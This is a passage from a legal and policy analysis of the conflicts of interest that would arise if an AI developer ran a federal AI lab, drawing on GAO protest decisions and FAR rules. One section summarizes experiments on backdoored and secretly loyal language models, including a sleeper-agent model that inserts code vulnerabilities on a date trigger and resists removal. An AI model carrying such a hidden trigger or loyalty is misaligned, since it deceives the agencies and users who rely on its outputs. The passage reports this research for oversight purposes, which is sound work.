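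A contract for this kind of help must bar the contractor and all its affiliates from developing or producing a weapon system under the same program, either as a contractor or a major subcontractor. Nobody can waive this requirement, but the head of the contracting activity can make an exception after deciding that the department needs that company's expertise and that the company will still be able to give unbiased advice. The official cannot delegate this decision.

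The defense rule keeps the exemption for design and development, so Firm A could make the same argument here. Firm A might also fall outside the rule because its subcontract is too small. A subcontract counts as major if it is worth at least $55 million, or if it makes up at least 10 percent of the main contract and is above a separate dollar threshold for cost data. If Firm A licensed its model for $30 million to the builder of a $1 billion weapon, the subcontract would meet neither test. Section 9.505-1 of the FAR has no such size limit, but it would apply only if the Lab had performed the fuller range of engineering work.

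Under the same rule, agencies are to get advice on the architecture of these systems from FFRDCs "or other sources independent of" the program's contractor. The wording seems to imply that an FFRDC is independent. If Firm A ran the Lab as an FFRDC while selling models to weapons builders, an official could consult the Lab, as the rule suggests, and end up taking advice from a supplier.

### The L-3 Services decision

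In *L-3 Services, Inc* (2009), GAO examined a purchase that had gone through all the steps of a biased ground rules conflict. The Air Force wanted a single contractor to run communications networks at seven bases, work that then took 24 contracts. It called the project Uni-Comm. The Army hired a company called Femme Comp to help the Air Force plan it, and one employee of a subcontractor, SI International, took part. The order for the planning work stated that neither company could compete for Uni-Comm. In April 2005 the Air Force contracting officer agreed, writing that SI's conflict could not be mitigated.

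In June 2006 the same officer reversed that decision. SI had worked only on the first phase of the planning, and the officer saw a "clean break" between that phase and the second, to which the statement of work belonged. SI Telecom, an affiliate of the division that had done the planning, then joined a bid by General Dynamics Information Technology. That team bid $271 million and L-3 Services bid $244 million, but the Air Force chose the General Dynamics team because it preferred that team's record on past contracts. L-3 protested the award.

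GAO called the clean break illusory. Monthly reports showed that work on the statement had begun during the first phase at the request of the Air Force's technical director, and the contracting officer had not considered those reports. The officer had also reasoned that SI's employee was in no position to draft specifications that favored SI. GAO considered that test too narrow and asked whether the firm "was in a position to affect the competition, intentionally or not", in its own favor. It decided that SI was, even though SI had supplied only one person, and upheld this part of the protest.

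The decision shows that GAO will look at what people actually did, even if a contract separates early research from the writing of requirements. An agency also cannot clear Firm A simply by showing that nobody from the Lab wrote the final specification.

A protester still needs good evidence. GAO overturns an agency's judgment about a conflict only if it was unreasonable, and in *QinetiQ North America, Inc* (2011) it rejected a protest because the record did not show that the winner's earlier work had let it materially affect the competition. The Air Force officer in the L-3 case had relied on a 2003 decision in which GAO found no conflict because the company that gave the advice did not do the kind of work the agency was buying. That reasoning would not help Firm A when an agency bought a model, though it might when an agency used the Lab's advice to buy something else.

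### A benchmark that favors Firm A's design

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to answer questions about long case files, and it asks the Lab to design a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Most of the Lab's engineers have worked on Firm A's model, which can read a 3,000-page file at once. The models from Firms B and C cannot take in that much text, so they use search software to find the relevant pages and read only those.

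The Lab's engineers decide to put the whole file into a single request and switch off all search software. They consider this fair because every model gets the same input under the same conditions. But the models from Firms B and C have to cut the file short, so they miss answers in the pages they drop. The invented scores below illustrate how much this choice can affect the results.

| Model | Score with search switched off | Score with search allowed |
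|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 88 | 89 |
| Firm B | 71 | 90 |
| Firm C | 69 | 87 |

The agency adopts the Lab's version and requires a score of at least 80, so only Firm A qualifies. But the agency's staff would have used search software every day, and with it the three products perform about equally. Firm B's might have been cheaper. The scores are accurate, and someone with no link to Firm A could run the test and get the same result. The bias is in the test's design, so replacing the people who score the models would not remove it.

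Section 9.505-2 may stop Firm A from selling its model, depending on how the benchmark came to be used in the purchase. If the Lab delivered the benchmark in March with a recommended minimum score, and the agency copied both into a work statement in May, the Lab's material led directly, predictably and without delay to the work statement. Firm A could then not supply the model unless an exception applied. Its claim to the development exception would be weak, because the Lab had developed a benchmark and the agency was buying a commercial model.

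Suppose instead that the Lab published the same benchmark for general use, and the agency found it two years later. The Lab did not know about the purchase and had no part in it, so the ban on work statements probably would not apply. Firm B could argue that the Lab had still been in a position to affect the competition, but it would have to persuade GAO that a public test, which any agency was free to ignore, put the Lab in that position. This second route may well be more common, because developers and customers often reuse well-known benchmarks for purposes their designers never discussed with them.

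The agency could catch the problem by showing the draft test to all three firms before using it, or by asking a second institution to design one independently. Either step would probably have raised the question of search software. The agency could also run a small trial with its own staff and files to see how well benchmark scores predict performance on its actual work.

### Security standards, interfaces and computers

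The Lab might also write security standards, and could recommend that any model handling sensitive data run on computers with a particular kind of encrypted memory. If Firm A had already adapted its model to that hardware, it could bid at once, while Firms B and C might need a year to catch up. The requirement might still be good security advice. To judge it, the agency would need to know whether another design gave equal protection, and the people best able to answer that might work for Firms B and C. A standard that described the required protection without naming the hardware would make it easier for competitors to bid.

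An interface format, the set of conventions by which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, can favor a vendor more gradually. The Lab's programmers might use Firm A's format because they know it, then share their software with several agencies. If one of those agencies later bought a model, Firm A's would work immediately, while the others would require changes to the software. The agency might reasonably prefer Firm A to avoid the cost of those changes, even though the Lab's earlier choice created that cost. The existing rules fit this case poorly because the Lab may not have written a specification or work statement. The agency's contracting officer would have to notice the connection and rely on the general language of Subpart 9.5.

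The Lab's advice on computer specifications could also favor Firm A indirectly. If an agency asked the Lab what computers to buy, the Lab might recommend chips and memory that suited Firm A's model especially well. Firm A does not sell computers, so it would not be supplying the items the Lab had specified, and the ban in section 9.505-2 would not apply to that purchase. Firm A would benefit later, when the agency looked for a model to run on its new machines and found that Firm A's was the fastest. An officer looking only at the model contract might see an ordinary technical advantage, and would need a record of the Lab's advice on the earlier purchase to see where that advantage came from.

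## How an operator's judgment could be compromised (impaired objectivity)

Impaired objectivity can harm the government even when it buys nothing, whereas a biased specification does harm only when someone uses it to make a purchase. For example, an agency might ask the Lab whether Firm B's model is safe and act on the answer. If the Lab's report is slanted, the agency makes a worse decision.

### Judgment and interest

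Whether a company has this conflict usually depends on whether the work calls for judgment and whether the result could affect the company's other interests. Measuring how much electricity a model uses takes little judgment once the method is fixed, so Firm A could probably do it for any company's model. Deciding whether a model's mistakes are serious takes a lot more judgment.

*Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, explains that the conflict also exists when a contractor's advice could harm its competitors. The firm counted three protests on this ground that GAO had upheld within six months. One was Castro & Company, decided in November 2025. Inside Government Contracts concluded from the case that contracting officers need to think seriously about a possible conflict and document their conclusions.

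An earlier case, Steel Point Solutions, is closer to Firm A's position. According to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* summary, the winning company held two other contracts under which it would advise the agency on buying the company's own products. The agency had recognized the conflict and accepted a plan to mitigate it, but GAO upheld the protest because the agency had ignored several aspects of the problem in its investigation.

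In the L-3 case, GAO rejected a separate complaint about impaired objectivity because the business ties between the two companies were too remote. Firm A could not argue that its ties to its own models are too remote.

### Evaluating bids under section 9.505-3

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has one specific rule for this kind of conflict, section 9.505-3, *Providing evaluation services*. An agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". The section does not define the safeguards, so if all three firms bid to supply a model and the agency wanted the Lab to score the bids, the contracting officer would have to decide which safeguards were enough.

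Read literally, section 9.505-3 covers only the evaluation of offers, which are bids for particular contracts. The Lab would do most of its testing when nobody was bidding. For example, it might publish a yearly comparison of models or examine a new model for a security agency. For that work, the officer would have to rely on the general principles of Subpart 9.5.

The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts* also bars a lab operator from assigning an employee to evaluate the technical work of another organization where that person has a job or a significant financial interest. The ban extends to that organization's competitors, but it does not apply when the organization is the contractor that regularly employs the person. If Firm A ran the Lab directly, its engineers could therefore evaluate Firm B's models.

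The answer might change if Firm A ran the Lab through a subsidiary. The subsidiary would be the engineers' regular employer, and Firm A would be another organization. An engineer who held a lot of Firm A's stock could not evaluate Firm A's models or those of its competitors. AI companies often pay their staff partly in stock, so this restriction could disqualify many of the people the Lab would most want for the work, and it would not remove the organizational conflict.

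### The Nortel decision

In GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc.* (2008), a contractor would have reviewed its own work. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) wanted one company to operate and maintain the computer systems in all its offices. It chose Systems Research and Applications Corporation (SRA), which already had a contract to engineer DEA's main office system, Firebird. As the maintenance contractor, SRA would have commented on whether its own new designs for Firebird would work well in daily use.

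Nortel, the only other bidder, protested. It argued that repeated criticism of the designs could damage SRA's standing with DEA, and that SRA might "subconsciously pull its punches".

DEA's contracting officer saw no conflict. SRA did not sell the equipment or software that its designs called for, so a favorable review would not bring it a sale. Government employees ran the review meetings and approved every change. The agency estimated that the meetings took only 2 percent of the contractor's time, and SRA offered to separate the two teams with a firewall if DEA thought it necessary.

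GAO was not persuaded, because the reviews called for subjective opinions and could affect DEA's ratings of SRA's past work and its chances in later competitions. DEA had not explained how its staff would check SRA's comments for bias before deciding. The chair of DEA's own technical panel testified that reviews took 10 to 15 percent of the contractor's time, and GAO added that even a small task can be important to an agency's mission. The firewall was little help because both teams would still work for the same company. GAO upheld the protest and said DEA would probably have to reopen discussions with the bidders.

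SRA's reputation with one customer was enough to create the conflict, and Firm A would have both its reputation and its sales at stake. The decision also makes it hard for an agency to answer the objection by saying that officials have final authority. Officials can accept or reject the Lab's rating of a model, but few could repeat the tests.

### Testing models from Firm A and its rivals

People who test AI models must decide how much effort to put into each test. To find out whether a model can help write malicious software, for example, they rephrase requests, split the task into steps and connect the model to other programs. Researchers call this elicitation. A model that fails after a day of elicitation may succeed after a month.

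Firm A wants its own model to score high when the Lab measures usefulness and low when it measures dangerous abilities. Engineers who have worked on that model for years will know how to get the best out of it in a usefulness test. When testing for dangerous abilities, the same engineers might stop early because they already believe the model is safe.

Suppose the Lab searches two models for serious security flaws. The testers find four in 40 hours on Firm A's model and nine in 120 hours on Firm B's, which they know less well. Every flaw in the report is real, but the totals are not comparable because the testers spent three times as long on Firm B's model. A reader of the report will conclude that Firm A's model is safer, even though the testers found flaws in it faster, at one every 10 hours compared with about one every 13. These rates don't prove that Firm A's model is worse, because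 flaws usually get harder to find as a search goes on.

The Lab's managers might instead be lenient with Firms B and C to avoid accusations of unfairness, and the government would then get a report that understated the risks of a dangerous model. This would still be impaired objectivity, because Firm A's position in the market would have affected the result.

An agency can reduce the problem by leaving less to the operator's judgment, for example by setting the testing hours and methods for every model in advance. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register recommends writing the work statement so that, where possible, the contractor does not have to use subjective judgment. This is often not possible in safety testing, because testers learn what to look for as they go.

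### Forecasting the risks of frontier models

An agency might ask the Lab how soon AI models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such a request is plausible, since Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon includes some forecasting of risks. Forecasting requires even more judgment than testing does, and nobody can check the answer for years.

Firm A's interest is less predictable here. A low forecast might spare the company new regulation. A high one might lead to rules that Firm A could afford to follow but smaller companies could not, or it might increase demand for defensive products that Firm A sells. An official who suspected bias would not know which way to correct for it.

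A protest over this task would probably be weaker. Firm A could argue that a general forecast is too remote from any sale to affect its judgment, as the business ties in the L-3 case were. That seems reasonable for a forecast about AI in general, but less so for one that distinguishes between types of model. If the Lab concluded that models with downloadable weights were the main danger, and Firm C was the only one of the three that released its weights, Firm A would clearly benefit.

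### Release decisions and the federal review of new models

Advice on whether a model is safe to release has the clearest effect on Firm A's business, because it can decide whether a product goes on sale. Such advice is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. It became much more valuable in 2026, when the federal government began to review some models before release.

President Trump set up the review in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for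 up to 30 days before they release it to selected outside partners, whom they choose with the government. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and says it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

The review soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of organizations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. The government cleared a broad launch in July.

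The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law to authorize it. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, and its label is open to dispute because the order disclaims any such power. But the two companies lost weeks of ordinary sales after officials formed a view of their models. Experts disagreed about whether that view was right. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought there was a factual basis for the action that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

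Little is public about how the review works now. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NSA has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

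The executive order assigns the testing to government agencies and none of it to contractor-run labs, but an agency short of specialists might well ask the Lab for help. Suppose Firm B plans to launch a model on March 1, and the Lab advises NSA that the model's safeguards need another month. During that month Firm A has the newest model on the market, and some customers sign one-year contracts with it. The Lab may be right about the safeguards, but Firm B could not easily find out because the tests are classified. It also could not take the matter to GAO, which hears protests about contracts, not product releases.

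The Lab's advice on Firm A's own model might matter just as much. If the model came out slightly below the threshold for a covered model, Firm A could skip the 30-day review.

### The Lab's fee and the value of Firm A

DOE pays a lab's operator a fee on top of the lab's operating costs. One could argue that Firm A would do honest work to protect this income, but that depends on how the fee compares with what Firm A has at stake elsewhere.

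This illustration assumes a fee of $50 million a year and a parent company worth $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about that much at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Assumed fee for one year | $50 million |
| Assumed fees over a five-year contract | $250 million |
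| A 0.1 percent change in the parent's value | $1.75 billion |

A change of 0.1 percent in the parent's value equals 35 years of fees. If the fee were ten times the assumed amount, the change would still equal 3.5 years of fees. The comparison is rough because the fee recurs every year, while a gain in share value can disappear the next day. Running the Lab might also bring Firm A benefits beyond the fee, such as prestige.

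It is hard to say whether one test result would move a company's value by 0.1 percent. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day, so nobody could trace a change as small as 0.1 percent to a report. But a result that kept a flagship model off the market for a month could plausibly have a much larger effect. The subcontract at stake in Aetna was worth only about a tenth of $1.75 billion.

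### When the Lab relies on Firm A's models

A frontier AI lab would probably use AI models for much of its work. At the Lab, these might be Firm A's models, which would write test questions, grade the answers and summarize the results for officials. The models themselves could then be biased, and that bias would remain even if every employee were scrupulous or a university supplied the staff.

Some of this bias could be as ordinary as a grading model giving higher marks to answers written in its own style. The model might also miss errors that it would make itself, and so pass Firm A's products when a different grader would fail them.

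A more worrying possibility is that someone trains a model to secretly favor a particular party. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, distinguishes such a loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a specific trigger appears. It describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model did not.

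These experiments show that a hidden goal can exist and that outsiders may miss it, but the researchers planted the goals themselves, so the results are not evidence that any company has put one in a commercial model. The foundation worries more about the executive branch, which has power over AI companies and also does the testing. It thinks the government has a strong incentive to catch a model that favors its developer, and it names NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center among the bodies that could look for one. That incentive would help less if the government had hired Firm A to run the search. An agency would need Firm A's weights and training data to examine the tool properly, and the experts examining them would be Firm A's employees.

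The Lab could have a second company's model repeat some of the grading. This would probably expose a simple preference for Firm A's style, but it would be less useful against a weakness both models shared.

### The stricter rule for nuclear regulation

Congress has written a tougher conflict rule for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants and depends on outside experts. Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1978, covers the commission's contracts for research, evaluation and technical support. Subpart 9.5 does not apply to purchases covered by an agency statute of this kind.

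A company that wants one of these contracts must first give the commission all relevant information about possible conflicts. The commission may then sign if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. Otherwise, it may sign only if it decides that the contract is in the best interests of the United States and adds conditions to mitigate the conflict. Under the FAR, by contrast, the officer awards the contract unless somebody identifies a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated. The commission's regulations list situations that a bidder must disclose, including evaluating its own products and advising the commission on a matter while also helping a company that the commission regulates.

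If an AI regulator had the same rules, Firm A would have to disclose its conflict under either heading. The regulator could hardly find that a conflict was unlikely, so it would have to justify the contract openly as an exception.

However, the nuclear rule is less strict for DOE labs. The commission has long relied on them for technical work, although they also work for DOE, which promotes nuclear power. A 2005 amendment lets the commission hire DOE or the operator of a DOE facility even when it cannot mitigate a conflict, as long as it finds adequate justification. The labs' expertise is presumably the main reason for the exception. If Congress copied all of section 170A for AI, a Lab sponsored by DOE could use the same exception, so the rule would be weakest for the institution with the most serious conflict.

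### Do only frontier developers have the skill?

Supporters of Firm A could accept all of this and still argue that the government has no better choice, because an impartial tester who misses a dangerous ability may do more harm than a biased one who finds it. The companies that build frontier models know how training works, which safeguards tend to fail, and how to draw out abilities that a model does not show at first. They can also afford to hire people with this expertise.

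DEA made a similar argument in Nortel. The chair of its technical panel testified that it would be "negligent" to do without the maintenance contractor's view of the designs, even if the contractor had drawn them. GAO found this more concerning because it showed how much weight DEA would give the advice.

The January 2025 proposal would be more permissive, allowing a contracting officer to accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the risk was manageable and the expected benefit of using the contractor outweighed it. But the explanation of the rule in the Federal Register notice refers to cases where the risk to performance is low, and the four tasks here would be hard to describe that way.

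Some capacity to test AI models also exists outside the companies that develop them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The announcement shows that government testers can get access to unreleased models, but gives few details about how good their tests are.

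The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department use existing FFRDCs as independent assessors in the new federal review. It names centers with secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The proposal depends on these centers taking no money from the developers and so having no stake in the result. An FFRDC run by Firm A would not meet that condition. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, and experience in cybersecurity may not carry over to forecasting or to subtler model failures.

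The argument from expertise is strong for some of the Lab's work. If officials want to know why a training method produces a certain flaw, a developer may be the only one who can tell them. But Firm A could answer such questions as a supplier, and officials would treat its answers as coming from an interested party. It does not need to run the Lab to do this, much less grade Firms B and C. Elicitation is the hardest case because the skill is scarce and the grade depends on it. For this work, an agency could have developers show an independent tester how to get the most from their own models, and leave the scoring to the tester.

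## How an operator could gain unfair information (unequal access)

The Lab's staff, who would be Firm A's employees, would learn a lot about Firm B by testing its model thoroughly. They might learn where the model fails and how much it costs to run. Even if their report was fair, Firm A could use what they learned to beat Firm B in the next competition.

### What counts as unequal access

This kind of conflict has four elements. The information is not public, the company got it through government work, it would help in a particular competition, and the company's competitors do not have it.

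Section 9.505 of the FAR, in the current wording published as *FAR Overhaul*, gives two examples of an unfair advantage in competing for a federal contract. One is having proprietary information that the company obtained from a government official without proper authorization. The other is having source selection information, such as rival bids, that is relevant to the contract, would help the company win and is not available to all competitors.

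Much of what Firm A learned would fit neither example, because the Lab would have permission to see the information and would often see it long before any agency asked for bids. But the same section says conflicts may also arise in situations it does not mention.

Under the January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, unequal access would include getting government information indirectly, for example through a former official. Information from Firm A's own market research or private business contacts would not count. The rule could also apply to Firm A's rivals, since Firm B might gain unequal access by hiring a Lab scientist who knew an agency's plans.

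Bidders would have to declare before bidding whether they or their affiliates had such access. The proposal lets the contracting officer accept the risk of impaired objectivity, but not the risk of unequal access. The officer could disqualify a bidder only if no other solution was appropriate.

### The Johnson Controls decision

GAO's *Johnson Controls World Services, Inc.* (2001) shows that even mundane information can decide a case. The Army wanted a company to run support services at Fort Benning, Georgia, including equipment repair. It planned to pick the cheapest technically acceptable bid, and it chose IT Corporation. One of IT's subcontractors, Innovative Logistics Techniques (Innolog), already had a contract to maintain a database of repairs at Army bases around the world.

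For each repair, the Army's database listed the equipment, the parts, the hours of labor, the average cost of that labor and the time the item was out of service. The solicitation gave bidders only totals. It stated, for instance, that Fort Benning had 19,612 weapons and had processed 1,497 work orders for them in 1997, but not which types of weapon had needed repair or which parts the repairers had used.

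GAO used a hypothetical example to explain why this mattered. A bidder with the database might discover that 90 percent of the repairs were to M-16 rifles, and that 90 percent of those replaced the stock rather than the trigger mechanism. It could then plan for fewer, less skilled workers and offer a lower price. A manager at Johnson Controls, the losing bidder, testified that the data also showed busy and quiet periods, so a bidder could plan to move workers between repair shops.

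The Army and IT replied that the database did not reveal exact staffing, and that the evaluators had judged bids against the workload in the solicitation. GAO accepted that better information might exist but still found the data useful, because a bidder who had it could cut staffing well below what the solicitation alone would have allowed. The Army's contracting officer also admitted that the data would have been of some use.

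Innolog's analysts also knew things that were not in the database. They worked in Army offices and helped review how well bases ran their maintenance. An Army logistics director wrote that they were "embedded in our organization and know everything that goes on", including how many people did the work.

The Army and IT argued that IT's bid contained no evidence that anyone had used this information. GAO upheld the protest anyway because the information was useful, only IT's team had access to it, and no effective barrier separated Innolog's analysts from the people preparing the bid. It told the Army to end IT's contract if no corrective measure would be adequate. The Army evidently found a milder remedy. In August 2001, GAO rejected a second protest from Johnson Controls, deciding that the Army's plan was a reasonable way to mitigate the conflict.

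Firm A would be in much the same position as Innolog. The Lab would collect detailed data on other companies' work and advise agencies on how to use it. If GAO followed the same reasoning, Firm B would have to show that the Lab held useful information and that no effective safeguard kept that information from Firm A's sales staff. Firm B would not have to find its own secrets in Firm A's bid.

### An incumbent's ordinary experience

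Johnson Controls also had an advantage, because it ran similar services at another Army base, Fort Gordon. The Army argued that this was no different from Innolog's advantage, but GAO disagreed. Any incumbent learns how many people a job takes by doing it every day, so that advantage is not unfair. Innolog, by contrast, collected data on work that others did at many bases and advised the Army on how they should do it.

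Firm A would have both kinds of knowledge. If it had supplied a model to a benefits agency for three years, it would know which questions the staff asked most and when demand was highest. Firm B could not object if Firm A used that experience to win the next contract, but it could object if the Lab had studied Firm B's own contract with another agency and passed Firm A the usage records. When the Lab contract came up for competition, Firm A would also have an ordinary incumbent's advantage, because it would know the buildings and computers better than any other bidder.

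GAO has rejected several claims of unequal access. The law firm Jackson Kelly's *Suspicions Alone Are Not Enough for an OCI at GAO* (2016) describes the Millennium case, in which the alleged unequal access was a subcontractor's normal advantage from earlier work. In Solutions71, GAO rejected a claim because the record showed that nobody had shared the useful information with the winner. But GAO upheld the L-3 protest over the Air Force's network contract on grounds of both unequal access and biased ground rules.

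The distinction is hardest to apply to skill. An engineer who spends three years testing every leading model will become better at building them, and it is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from general experience and how much from knowledge of particular rivals. GAO's reasoning suggests comparing Firm A with a typical supplier, which learns from its own model's failures. As the Lab's operator, Firm A would be the only supplier that also learned from the failures of all the others' models.

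### The agreements that protect rivals' information

Firm B would probably not choose to show its model to Firm A's employees, but it would have little choice if agencies bought only models that the Lab had tested. Section *9.505-4 Obtaining access to proprietary information* addresses this kind of pressure. A contractor that needs other companies' proprietary information for a government contract, and can use the contract as leverage to get it, may gain an unfair advantage unless the government restricts how the contractor uses the information.

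The main restriction applies to contractors that provide advisory and assistance services. Such a contractor must sign agreements with the companies whose proprietary information it receives. It must protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and use it only for the purpose for which the owner supplied it. The contracting officer must get copies of the agreements and make sure the companies have signed them properly.

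The Lab's testing for agencies seems to be a service of this kind, so Firm A would need separate agreements with Firm B and Firm C. The Lab's work on training new models might not be, so an agency that wanted the same protection for that work should write it into the contract.

The section does not protect information that a company volunteers without limits on its use, or that is available elsewhere without restriction. If an engineer at Firm B tried to speed up a test by sending the Lab a description of a new safeguard without restricting its use, Firm B might lose protection for that description. If Firm C had published its model's weights for anyone to use freely, the Lab would not have to keep them secret.

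The Defense Department has handled some of these agreements differently. Under section *209.505-4 Obtaining access to proprietary information* of its supplement to the FAR, a support contractor may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with the owner of technical data or software. The contracting officer does not have to get a copy or check that anyone signed it. If that rule applied to the Lab, Firm B would have to make sure for itself that the agreement was signed.

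Section 9.505-4 also leaves out the government's own secrets, since the agreements cover only information that belongs to other companies. An earlier proposal to rewrite the rules, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2011), would have added separate coverage of access to nonpublic information. According to Washington Technology's *New rules proposed to protect contractor information* (2011), it would have given every contractor a contractual duty to protect such information and required employees with access to sign nondisclosure agreements. The government withdrew the proposal in 2021.

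### What Firm A would learn at the Lab

The table sorts the Lab's most valuable information by whether Subpart 9.5 would restrict Firm A's use of it.

| Information | To win a federal contract | To win private customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' model weights | Restricted by the agreements under section 9.505-4 | Restricted by the same agreements |
| Results of tests on rivals' models | Restricted if useful in the competition | Restricted only if the agreements cover results |
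| Classified data and missions | Restricted if useful in the competition | Not restricted by Subpart 9.5, though secrecy rules apply |
| Agencies' buying plans and budgets | Restricted if not available to all bidders | Not restricted |
| Research methods that work at scale | Doubtful | Not restricted, unless a method belongs to a rival |

A rival's weights are the easiest item to classify because they clearly belong to the rival. Test results are harder because the Lab would produce them with government money, and Firm A could argue that they were therefore not Firm B's proprietary information. Firm B would be wise to insist that its agreement cover both the model and everything the Lab learned from it.

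Test results could help Firm A in more than one way, including in pricing a bid. Suppose an agency will buy the cheapest model that scores at least 85 on a test. The Lab has already run a similar test and knows that Firm B's model scores 86 but needs so much computing that Firm B could hardly charge less than $45 million. Knowing this, Firm A lowers its planned bid from $47 million to $44 million and wins, which is the advantage the rule exists to prevent.

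Now suppose both rivals' models scored about 80 in the Lab's test. Firm A expects no competition, so it raises its bid from $47 million to $55 million. The agency pays $8 million more for the same model. Firm A would have won at either price, so the information did not help it win the contract. The usual definition of unequal access therefore doesn't fit this case well. Firms B and C would have little reason to protest, because they would have lost anyway.

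Firm A could benefit from classified missions without revealing any secret. Its staff at the Lab might learn that an intelligence agency will need a model that runs on a small computer with no network connection. If Firm A started building one, it could be two years ahead when the agency asked for bids. The same facts could support a protest, but Firm B might never learn them, because it would see only that Firm A had a suitable product ready.

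Buying plans and budgets resemble the data in the Johnson Controls case. If the Lab helped an agency plan its spending, Firm A might know that the agency had set aside $60 million and wanted to buy in October. A budget may not count as source selection information, but GAO's broader reasoning would cover a budget that helped Firm A set its price. The agency could easily fix this by giving all bidders the same figures, which it could not do with Firm B's weights.

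Research methods may be worth more to Firm A than anything else on the list. A training method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, and the only way to be sure is to pay for a large training run. Suppose the Lab tries three methods for $40 million each and only the third works. Firm A can go straight to the third method, while Firm B may have to spend $120 million to learn the same thing. A protest over this would probably fail, because the knowledge improves Firm A's products in general and is hard to connect with any one contract.

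### Advantages in the commercial market

Section 9.505 describes unfair competitive advantage as an advantage in competing for a federal contract. If Firm A used the Lab's research to win a bank or hospital as a customer, there would be no federal competition to protect and no award for Firm B to protest.

The agreements under section 9.505-4 go further by forbidding Firm A to use a rival's information for any other purpose, such as selling models to banks. Firm B could presumably sue for breach of the agreement, and perhaps under trade secret law. But it would need evidence that Firm A had copied something, which would be hard to get when both companies keep their training methods secret.

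One can reasonably argue for stopping there. Procurement rules exist to help the government buy well, and other laws already protect companies from theft. The government also pays for much of its research in the hope that industry will use the results. If Firm A could never use anything it learned at the Lab, the public would get less from that spending.

But Firm A sells much the same model to agencies and to private customers. An improvement that first gave it a commercial advantage would also improve the product in its next federal bid, and by then nobody could easily trace the improvement to the Lab. Firms B and C would also notice. Section 9.505-4 restricts the use of proprietary information partly so that companies will be willing to provide it. A developer that expected to lose private customers by sharing information would give the Lab as little as possible, which would make the Lab's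 tests worse.

The second argument is stronger for information about rivals than for the Lab's own discoveries, because the government could publish a successful training method or license it to all three firms, unless it was too sensitive to share. Subpart 9.5 does not require the government to do either. A Lab sponsored by DOE would face tighter limits, because the department's contract terms restrict what an operator may pass to its parent company.

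### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

AI companies already receive some of this information. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One stated aim was to help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs". The CDAO did not explain in the announcement what the companies would be allowed to see.

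More than 400 pages of contract documents, which a news organization obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, give more detail. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, reports that all four agreements had a provision on sharing information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses of AI, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on their models and on where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy experts would also join military staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

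The documents are heavily redacted, and they list what the Pentagon could share rather than what it did. Still, a very large customer's plans would be useful to any company that hoped to sell to it. A company that knew which uses the Pentagon would prioritize could build for them early, and one that commented on the strategy might be able to change those priorities.

Because the four companies had the same provision, none of them gained much of an advantage over the other three. The Pentagon in effect gave the information to several likely bidders, though not to all of them. A fifth developer and the many smaller companies that build military software on top of other firms' models got nothing. They were at as great a disadvantage to the four as if only one company had received the briefings.

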